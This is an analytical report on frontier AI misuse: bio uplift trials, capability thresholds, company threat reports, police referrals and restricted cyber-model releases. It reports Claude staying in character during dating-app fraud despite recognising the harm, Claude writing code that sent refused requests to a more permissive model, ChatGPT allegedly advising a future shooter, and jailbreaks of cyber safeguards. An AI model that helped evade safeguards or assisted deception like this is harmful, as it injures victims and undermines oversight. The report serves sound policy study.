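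Other recent tests have no human participants. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes several that measure what OpenAI's model can do alone, including one in which it works through a simulated laboratory procedure. Such a test would be better evidence about uplift if attackers could hand the physical work to automated equipment, since a novice's lack of manual skill would then matter less.

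In cyberattacks, it is already close to normal for an AI agent to do the work itself, because it can carry out an attack as well as plan it. Anthropic's cyber evaluations of Mythos 5.1 measure the model's own ability to find and exploit software flaws. For a novice who could exploit nothing unaided, almost everything the agent achieves is uplift. A professional would gain mainly speed, and measuring that would take a trial with professionals. A benchmark score is still only a rough guide to either gain, because a real network may have staff who notice the intrusion and stop it.

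### From results to thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons and closely resembles the older CBRN-3. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

A model can be treated as CB-1 without any trial showing that it helps novices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats that model as CB-1. Anthropic had explained its reasoning three weeks earlier in the card for Mythos 5.1. Because it is hard to be fully confident that a model crosses this threshold, the company assumes that it does if earlier, weaker models already did. Automated tests add some support. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of virology knowledge where human experts average 0.22. But mid-2025 models had also outscored experts on such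 tests, and they gave Hong and colleagues' volunteers little help.

It would be hard for companies to wait for a positive trial before adding safeguards. Anthropic turned on its stricter protections in May 2025, before the laboratory trial began. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI decided in July, while the volunteers were still at work, to treat ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology. The trial's results came out in February 2026. They suggest that the companies' caution prevented less harm by novices than the companies may have feared. They don't show that the caution was a mistake, because nobody knew the answer at the time and the trial does not rule out a doubling of novices' success.

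For CB-2 the presumption is the opposite, and Anthropic has relied on weaknesses that its experts observed. It placed Opus 5.5 below the threshold because the model shared several faults that had kept Mythos 5.1 below it. Mythos 5.1 had produced few new ideas and shown poor strategic judgement. In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below the threshold.

Anthropic narrowed its definition of the CB-2 threshold between February and June 2026. In February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups trying to make new weapons. By June it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still placed the model below CB-2, which it called "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the old wording covered significant help of any kind,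 while the new wording counts only the replacement of scarce experts. Under the old wording, Anthropic came close to saying in June that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic says it narrowed the test because scarce expertise is currently the main barrier to a new weapon. That may be true, but a company invites suspicion when it redefines a threshold just as its models approach it. The change had less practical effect than it might have, because Anthropic still restricted access to advanced biology on Fable 5 and its successors.

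Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but doubts that this testing method would reveal a sudden jump in advance. Scores rise a little with each model, and Anthropic decides whether they have risen enough. Mowshowitz wants to know what score would have changed the decision. Someone may eventually find a way around the weaknesses that now hold the models back.

That worry seems justified, partly because the discovery need not involve a new model. The teams using Mythos 5.2 reported operational problems caused by the tools around the model rather than its abilities, and a software update could fix those months after the threshold decision. Unlike the argument for CB-1, the argument from weaknesses also fails if users learn to compensate for the faults, for example by checking the model's ideas with a second model.

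More frequent trials would help, but they are expensive. In an outside review of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted how much the CB-2 decision depends on evaluations that require a lot of human labor. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that it doesn't expect to advance the frontier.

### How far volunteers resemble attackers

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The newest Anthropic model in their trial, Claude Opus 4.1, became available four days before the trial ended. The models were at least six months old when the results were published, and Anthropic has released several more capable ones since. People may also have become better at using models. In the trial, two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, although heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells.

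The volunteers had some disadvantages that an attacker wouldn't have. They couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. An attacker could keep working for a year, recruit a friend with laboratory experience or switch to an easier weapon. But the volunteers had equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one working project. It isn't obvious which set of differences matters more.

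Neither this trial nor Anthropic's planning trial had a group that used a model with its safeguards on. Clymer and colleagues' safety case requires such a group. Without one, a developer has to combine uplift measured in novices with jailbreaking times measured in experts, even though the two groups may be very different.

Attackers may also be trained scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September 2026 that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. Trained scientists are better able to spot the mistakes that defeated the volunteers, so a trial that finds no effect for beginners is poor evidence about how much a model would help scientists.

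## Observed use: what monitoring catches and misses

Volunteers in a trial attempt the tasks that researchers set them. Outsiders learn what real attackers attempt, and how far they get, largely from what the companies' own investigators notice and choose to publish.

### From a flag to a ban

Monitoring usually begins when an automated system flags a conversation. At OpenAI, trained staff then review the flag in context, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Investigators can also look for related activity elsewhere. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes how investigators used shared web hosting to trace one account to about 70 news sites that had looked independent. The developer can then ban the accounts, train its automated systems to recognise similar behaviour, and warn the authorities,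 the victims or other AI companies.

Investigators need this wider view because a harmful scheme can consist of conversations that each look harmless. Anthropic found a China-based studio that used Claude to play the matches on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas chatted with at least 25,000 people, who had to pay for more messages once they used up their quota. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

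Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse after its automated safeguards and investigators found them. About two thirds of them had used AI to write malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

### What "disrupted" can mean

The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the illicit copying of models. The users included suspected state groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and lone activists. Some had already done a great deal of damage before Anthropic acted.

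In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, think tanks and media outlets. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including party donor and member records. They also built a dark-web service where anyone could look up people linked to the targeted political movement. The activist used stolen access keys throughout the month-long campaign, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

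Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to leak it, were faster. At one software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. They also stole a victim's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The one-month repair time in Clymer and colleagues' safety case would be too slow to stop attackers like these.

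Anthropic can sometimes stop an influence operation before it reaches anyone, because the people behind it write their material with Claude first. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on its 70 fake news sites, but Anthropic found little sign that real people had engaged with them. In the Central African Republic, by contrast, the organiser of a Russian state-aligned operation used Claude to produce pro-Russian stories that a radio station in Bangui broadcast daily. When Claude refused a request to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led security forces to act against them, the organiser attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic identified this operation only after a tip from outside researchers who investigate the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation.

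Anthropic believes the hacking campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That is plausible, since one person attacked 42 organisations, but there is no comparison group to test it against. The attackers used familiar techniques, such as phishing and stolen passwords. Claude seems mainly to have saved them labour, which would raise the number of attempts in the risk model even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed.

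### Biology that Anthropic could not classify

The five biology cases are harder to judge. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. It withheld their countries and institutions, partly because identifying the scientists could put them in danger.

| Research | Effect of the biology classifier | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Blocked the grant application | Banned the accounts in May 2026; the operator returned within days |
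| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Banned the account |
| How poxviruses suppress the immune system | Allowed a full grant application | Banned the account |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Largely allowed the work | Banned the account for evading regional limits |
| Redesigning toxins | Largely allowed the work | Banned two accounts for evading regional limits |

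The chikungunya case began when the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could support better vaccines or a more dangerous virus, and the scientists planned to do it at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that sold AI access to dozens of life scientists in countries where the company offers no service. It banned the accounts and alerted the authorities and other AI companies. The operator returned within days and later changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to a more permissive competitor. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

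David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative had taken comfort from Anthropic's statement that it disrupted every case. In this case the ban delayed the operator by a few days, so "disrupted" describes what Anthropic did to the accounts better than what happened to the research.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says its classifiers would have blocked the work on stronger models, and judges that these weaker ones gave mostly clerical help. If so, the safeguards reduced the uplift without stopping the project. The blocked user moved to a less protected model, as in the displacement example, but here the same company had made both models.

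In the other three cases the classifier mostly did what Anthropic had designed it to do: keep novices away from known weapons. It was not meant to stop experts from studying new molecules that could become either painkillers or poisons. The bans in the venom and toxin cases were also based on the users' location. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken the location rule.

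Narayanan and Kapoor had hoped that reviewing whole accounts would supply the context missing from a single request. Here, Anthropic's review revealed a lot, including state funding, disguised identities and, in one case, an instruction to keep a toxin's identity vague in progress reports. That was enough to cause concern, but it didn't establish what anyone meant to do with the results. Anthropic points out that the scientists themselves may not know. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive.

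Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm. That search gives a better idea of how common potentially harmful research is than five chosen cases do, though it covers only activity Anthropic could link to those institutions.

### Selected cases and missing totals

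Threat reports show that people misuse commercial models and that companies catch some of the misuse, but not what share they catch. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which are not typical misuse. A short report isn't a sign of a safe model, because a company finds more misuse as its detection improves and has nothing to report if it never looks.

Anthropic also has an interest in how the cases look. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the report, according to an Associated Press story that WDBO carried as *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. In the story, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called it uncomfortable that AI companies have to make such judgements for society without democratic oversight. Still, Anthropic included unflattering details, such as the operator's quick return and the outside tip.

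The reports are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a report from 8 October 2026 on "false front" operations, and according to Anthropic, Google published a tracker earlier in the year on attempts to copy its models. Anthropic's report covers seven kinds of harm. Readers can't tell which company misses the most misuse when the reports cover such different subjects. To make that comparison possible, the companies would need to count the same kinds of misuse over the same period and state how much traffic they searched.

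Developers could estimate how much their monitoring misses by planting test cases. Suppose independent testers run 100 realistic harmful projects through ordinary accounts, and the developer's monitoring flags 60. If the developer has also found 30 real projects of the same kind, the true number is probably around 50. The estimate would be too low if real attackers hide better than the testers do.

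Outsiders have tested ChatGPT's protections for teenagers in a similar way. In one test, the system failed to alert parents to signs of suicide risk (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, Los Angeles Times). The child safety group Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas of ChatGPT for Teens and rated it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). These testers knew what the system should have caught because they had written the conversations themselves, but with real users, a miss often comes to light only after someone has been hurt.

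### Why Fable and Mythos hardly appear

Only one case in Anthropic's report, which concerned illicit copying, involved Claude Fable or the Mythos models. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce what these models can do in a harmful cyber operation. But the models may also be absent from the other cases because attackers had little time to use them, or because few could get access.

Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so the public could use it for less than three of the nine months. The dating apps, the French-speaking activist's campaign and at least four of the five biology cases had come to Anthropic's attention or were under way before its release. Anthropic may also not have finished investigating misuse from July and August when it published in September.

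The Mythos models were not open to the general public. One Russian-speaking extortionist tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model and failed every time. Anthropic's security succeeded, but these attempts didn't test how well the model's refusals or classifiers would have worked against that person.

A new model's absence from the cases in a report is weak evidence that its safeguards are better than those on older models. As an invented example, suppose a report contains 30 cases, spread evenly over nine months and over all the traffic. If a new model handles a tenth of the traffic in the last three months, it should account for one case on average. Even if its safeguards are no better, there is about a 37% chance that it accounts for none.

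The best evidence for the safeguards comes from biology. The bird flu researcher stayed on weak models, and Fable's classifier blocked nearly all biology questions at launch. But the blocked questions went to Opus 5, so any harmful help a user got this way would have come from an Opus model. Short exposure and limited access could fully explain the absence of cyberattacks. Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing the number of harmful attempts detected per million conversations for each model over the same months, and how many of those attempts succeeded.

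### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that an 18-year-old killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the account in June 2025, and some recommended telling the police. Leaders overruled them because the conversations did not meet the company's "higher threshold" for a referral. OpenAI banned the account, according to a CBS News report cited in OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*.

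The automated flag and the human review had both worked, so better detection would have made no difference. The ban took one tool away from the user but alerted nobody who could visit them, speak to their family or check whether they had weapons.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026), a Canadian Press report, quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, "could have prevented the tragedy". A call could have done so only if the police had taken it seriously, found grounds to act and kept the shooter from weapons for eight months. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without it, the province could not easily judge how clear the warning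 had been.

The model's own training may also have failed. In November, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quoted ChatGPT as replying "You can still be twisted" and "Just be clever about it".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for the failure to alert the police. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI promised to get information to Canadian authorities quickly when it makes a referral, to direct people in distress to local help and to get better at detecting users who repeatedly break its rules. OpenAI set out its referral policy in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). According to Rijo, OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user does not state a target, a method and a time.

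US state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in 2026 over harm to users. A complaint gives only one side's account, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records of what its staff knew and decided, which threat reports mostly leave out.

### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with a report on the second half of 2026. It also said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests. The number could reflect more threats, more users, better detection or a lower threshold for referral. OpenAI has not promised to include referral counts by country or the number of banned accounts in the reports.

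*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes further limits that OpenAI has announced for ChatGPT. The chatbot will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking and even if the detail is available elsewhere. It will be able to end a chat when someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may suspend the account if this keeps happening. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when their questions seem harmless. The limits will withhold some legitimate answers from historians without preventing someone planning an attack from looking up much of the same material.

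A lower threshold for referring users to the police would catch more attackers but also report more innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff review 10,000 flagged accounts in a quarter, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. Under a high threshold, the company refers 200 people, including five of the ten. Under a lower one, it refers 2,000, including eight. The lower threshold gives the police a chance to stop three more attackers, but also sends them the names of 1,797 more people who would not have attacked anyone.

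A mistaken referral can do far more harm than a mistaken refusal. OpenAI cited news of an arrest in Brazil as evidence that its referrals help. Rijo reports that the authorities held a 36-year-old farmer for 54 days, accusing him of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life. But if the lawyer is right about the missing replies, investigators lacked context that could change the meaning of the man's messages.

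### Detection and privacy

OpenAI's systems must examine private conversations to find a threat, and someone must decide to tell an outsider before the company can act on it. When a government asks for a user's data, OpenAI requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that someone faces death or serious injury. Its figures for July to December 2025 show the outcomes of those requests.

| Type of request | Received | Led to disclosure |
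|---|---|---|
| Account information, without conversations | 224 | 146 |
| Content of conversations | 75 | 62 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 |

In those six months OpenAI disclosed data in response to 209 government requests. In a single quarter of 2026 it made about as many referrals on its own initiative. The periods differ and a referral isn't the same as a disclosure, but OpenAI may now send the police as many cases by its own choice as it does in response to legal demands. Police who request data usually need legal authority, often from a court, whereas OpenAI's staff decide whether to make a referral. The privacy policy gives them wide discretion, since the clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, allows disclosure that OpenAI believes in good faith is necessary to protect the safety of "our users, or others".

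People may also write less openly if they think a chatbot company could report them. Someone who stops telling ChatGPT about violent thoughts loses a possible route to help, and OpenAI gets no warning. No published figures show how often this happens.

Protecting teenagers creates a similar difficulty, because a company must work out who is a teenager. According to Constantin, OpenAI estimates age from signals such as behaviour, and adults it mistakes for teenagers can prove their age through an outside company. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* accepts that safety and privacy sometimes conflict, but warns that people have used child safety as an excuse to weaken privacy. The conflict depends partly on design. For example, a company that gives everyone the safer settings by default has less need to guess anyone's age.

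For business customers, the main conflict is over record-keeping. Some use a service with "zero data retention", where the provider does not keep the content of their conversations. A hospital or law firm has good reason to want this, but it leaves investigators little to review later. Anthropic now argues that providers need to retain some data to offer advanced biological capabilities safely. After Anthropic banned the chikungunya platform's accounts in May, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

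## Restricting who can use a model: the evidence from staged releases

A biology classifier often can't tell a vaccine researcher from someone planning an attack, and telling defenders from attackers can be even harder in cybersecurity. A defender may need an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break in or take control, to prove that the flaw is real, and an attacker wants the same code. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it. That is probably too strong, since a model can improve faster at one than at the other, but attackers and defenders both want both skills.

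A classifier that reads only the request can't distinguish a security professional from a criminal who asks for the same thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 professionals and 50 criminals ask for the same kind of exploit. The classifier can allow all of the requests or none. If the developer instead checks who is asking, and wrongly admits 5 criminals and turns away 500 professionals, 9,500 professionals still get help. Even a mediocre check on people can therefore do better than a classifier that reads requests perfectly. However, some criminals will adapt by stealing a professional's account instead of applying for access.

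### How developers sort users

The strictest method is to pick the users by hand, as Anthropic did in April 2026. OpenAI began with looser restrictions, planning that month to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme if they passed verification checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Approved users got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refused fewer requests.

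By August OpenAI was sorting users by type of work as well as identity. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) describes the two tiers of the company's Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating incidents. Daybreak Red also supports simulated attacks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a few approved Red customers and planned to give the other Red customers access over the following weeks. Everyone else gets OpenAI's general models with restrictions. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, those restrictions stopped almost all exploit work.

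OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber extra training in security work and says it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, so someone who jailbreaks Astra still doesn't have GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic mostly offers approved users the same model it offers the public, with fewer safeguards, so someone who fully jailbreaks the public model has the restricted one.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Under an initiative called Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations could use it to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about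 150 more organisations.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 as identical except for the limits on what Fable's users can do. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic went from judging that no existing safeguards were good enough to selling a public version in less than three months. The safeguards may have improved that quickly, or Anthropic may have become more willing to rely on them. The blanket block on biology at launch suggests that Anthropic had not yet built the precise safeguard it wanted, at least for that field.

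Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The dispute seems to have been about whether people could jailbreak Fable, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. Anthropic replied that nobody had shown it evidence of a broad or universal jailbreak. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

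For 19 days, a rule meant to keep the model from some foreigners also kept it from American defenders. Vetting a few hundred organisations in advance is feasible, but the company could not sort millions of existing customers overnight using information it had never collected.

In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again share one underlying model but have different safeguards. When Fable's safeguards flag a cybersecurity request, most Claude applications pass it to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Flagged biology requests still go to Opus 5. Security teams can apply for the advanced capabilities through the Cyber Verification Programme, and life scientists have a programme of their own.

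Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic created the security programme in October by merging Glasswing with its existing verification scheme into three tiers of access. Anthropic had begun with a short list and OpenAI with broad verification, but by the autumn both had tiers and kept their strongest cyber settings for the fewest people.

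Fable and Mythos share a model, so keeping unapproved people away from Mythos achieves little if they can defeat Fable's safeguards. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which is encouraging, but experts at the UK AI Security Institute broke the cyber safeguards of another model that had passed the same test.

### How long the lead lasted

Some observers suspected that the restriction was mostly publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, also from DeepLearning.AI, compared the restriction with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

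If the trend had continued, other developers would have reached the same level of exploitation around November. That gives a rough upper estimate of how much time restricting access could gain. Several comparisons suggest the real lead was shorter.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 ranked among the strongest models in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber evaluation, though that doesn't mean it equaled Mythos. Anyone could use GPT-5.5, and the institute's experts had broken its cyber safeguards in only six hours. A skilled attacker may therefore have had help from a near-frontier model within weeks of the Mythos announcement.

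The scores that Anthropic published with Fable 5.2 allow a later comparison. CyScenarioBench is a test of offensive hacking.

| Model | Release in 2026 | CyScenarioBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 61.7% |
| Opus 5.5, without safeguards | September | 67.6% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November | 61% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | 76.3% |

GPT-6 Cyber roughly matches Mythos 5.1, which would put OpenAI about two months behind Anthropic. But the two companies' models were tested on different tasks, so a gap of a point or two between their scores means nothing, and even a larger gap is uncertain. Mythos 5.1 is probably better at hacking than the April preview, and if so, OpenAI had probably matched the preview before November.

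The score for Opus 5.5 is a bigger problem for restricting a particular model. Opus 5.5 is the model Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, but with its safeguards off it beat Mythos 5.1, introduced only about three weeks earlier. It also scored higher at rediscovering known flaws (81.3% against 78.3%). Anthropic therefore puts cyber safeguards on Opus too and lets approved teams apply to have them adjusted. In practice the company has to restrict a set of abilities, which more models gain every few months.

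Outside testing also shows how quickly the offensive security abilities of OpenAI's models are improving. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that tests models against real offensive security problems, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had solved 34. An attacker who has only the previous model is at a real disadvantage against a defender who has the newest one. Developers can renew defenders' advantage by delaying each new model's general release, although the older abilities keep spreading.

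The lead over other developers was therefore between a few weeks and seven months. The lead over the general public lasted nine weeks, or longer if Fable's safeguards work.

### What defenders did with the time

A head start reduces harm only if someone repairs the software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June. In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gave a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws. Both figures count flaws found, not flaws repaired, and outsiders can't check most of them.

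Outsiders can check a much smaller part. Anthropic reports some flaws directly to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and keeps a public ledger of them. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and called the results "a staggering failure". The count of flaws reported but not fixed comes from Poireault's coverage of that review, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The figures on outside checking come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

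| Position on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models had found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

Garrity divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings, which gives a rate of about 0.6%. That is unfair to the programme, because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them. As a share of the flaws Anthropic had reported, the rate is about 4%. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds, in the programme's defence, that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own software and quietly patch.

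Even 4% is low after seven months, though the ledger may be out of date because Anthropic updates it in occasional large batches. On 30 November EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, or about 12%. If the whole increase since 2 November was new work, maintainers were fixing roughly 400 flaws a month. At that rate, and with no new reports, they would need another 11 months to fix the rest, which is longer than even the longest estimate of Anthropic's lead.

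The queue grew between 8 September and 2 November, as Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total and recorded 15 more fixes. The number marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670, which Garrity takes as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, those flaws may get fixed sooner, but finding them did not require a restricted model. This fits Epoch AI's doubts about how much Mythos added to finding flaws.

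Garrity also notes that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and infers that the danger was overstated. But attacks would also be rare if defenders had found the flaws first, which was the aim of Glasswing, so the low figure isn't enough to show that the danger was overstated.

Human review is the limiting step. Anthropic found that its reviewers couldn't keep up, and in October it launched a scanning service for open-source projects that choose to join. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the checking onto maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Curl may not be typical, since outside reviewers had confirmed 94% of the findings they checked across the wider programme. Its code is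 also among the most closely inspected on the internet, and a less careful project might have had more serious flaws.

A model that writes patches as well as bug reports could relieve some of this pressure. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of them previously unknown. According to O'Shei, OpenAI had also demonstrated an automated process that patched hundreds of kernel flaws. Someone still has to check that each patch doesn't break anything, and every organisation running Linux then has to install it.

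### Who gets defended

Under these programmes, a private company decides who gets the best defensive tools first. Anthropic's launch partners were mostly very large firms, and three of them (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Developers also have a commercial interest in the approvals, because they sell the access they restrict. Shao reports that OpenAI sees security as an important route to business sales, and that the research firm Gartner expects worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to reach $51.3 billion in 2026.

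The best reply is that a fix in widely used software protects people who had no part in the programme. If Apple repairs a flaw in its phones, every owner who installs the update benefits, so it makes sense to start with the organisations whose code the most people use. But this argument doesn't extend to a town hospital with a badly configured network. No large vendor will find that mistake, and the hospital may never get access to a model that could.

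O’Shei raises a related worry that companies with security budgets get time to prepare, while the volunteers who maintain open-source code have to deal with whatever the automated tools find. Both developers have offered some help. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, but credits are less useful to a volunteer who has 30 reports waiting and two free evenings a week. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes another option, in which approved security companies use the models on behalf of their customers. This could help the town hospital if it already pays such a company.

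Anthropic will soon have to decide how much time to give maintainers to fix serious flaws. Starting in January 2027, it plans a 30-day disclosure period for them. Security researchers normally publish a flaw when such a period ends, which pushes slow vendors to act. If maintainers keep fixing flaws at close to the recent rate, many serious ones could become public before a patch exists.

Restricting access also hinders ordinary security staff. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. Applicants whom the developer has rejected or not yet answered have to use a model that treats exploit research as suspicious.

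### Stolen and misused access

Approved accounts are valuable to thieves because the safeguards on them are weaker. The Russian-speaking extortionist tried and failed to reach Anthropic's pre-release model, but the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and the activist who attacked European political parties both used stolen keys for weeks. Those keys gave access to ordinary models, and similar thefts from a customer with reduced safeguards would do more damage.

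The risk that someone steals or misuses access grows with every organisation a developer admits. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of this per year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one case in a year is then about 40% with 50 organisations, about 87% with 200 (roughly Glasswing's size after June), and close to 100% with 1,000. The 1% is invented, but the risk would still rise with each added organisation if the true figure were higher or lower. Admitting more small defenders makes the programme fairer but also makes theft or misuse more likely, so a developer that widens access has to rely more on detecting such cases quickly.

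Monitoring is the main way to notice them. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Fable data for 30 days by default. For customers who can't accept this, it is preparing automated monitoring of data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible customers can keep using Fable 5.2 with zero data retention and without the new monitoring.

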